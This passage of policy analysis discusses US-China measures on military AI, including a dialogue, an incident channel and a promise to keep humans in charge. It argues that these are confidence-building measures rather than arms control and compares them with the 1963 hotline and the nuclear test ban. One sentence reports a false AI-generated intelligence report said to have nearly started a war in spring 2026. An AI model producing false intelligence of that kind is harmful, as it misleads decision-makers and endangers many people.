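War on the Rocks argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they restrain neither country and include no means of verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid a war that neither wants. That risk may be real, as War on the Rocks cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that is said to have nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026.

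This description fits the dialogue and the incident channel, but the November promise is harder to classify. Scharre and Lamberth count even an unwritten understanding as arms control if it changes what states do, so a promise to keep humans in charge would qualify if either army changed its plans because of it. No outsider can tell whether this has happened. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the promise will work.

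Confidence-building measures can still be useful. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies at sea. But states can easily abandon such measures. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention also relies on yearly reports as a confidence-building measure, and many members do not submit them.

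Yang thinks the hotline is the wrong model for AI. A few governments control all the nuclear weapons, so a call between two leaders can stop a crisis, but private companies build most advanced AI, and people around the world use the same models. A government can warn a rival only about incidents it knows of, and in the United States the main legal duties to report AI incidents come from state laws such as California's. A useful channel would therefore need technical staff and a steady supply of information from companies, as well as an official on each side to take calls.

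Supporters of the talks hope they will lead to firmer limits. The hotline agreement of June 1963 came less than two months before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scharre and Lamberth also find that successful agreements often build on earlier ones. But the hotline probably did not produce the test ban, since both followed a crisis that brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and the test ban talks had begun years earlier. Governments accepted the test ban partly because they could detect most violations from outside, which they cannot yet do for most of the limits proposed for AI.
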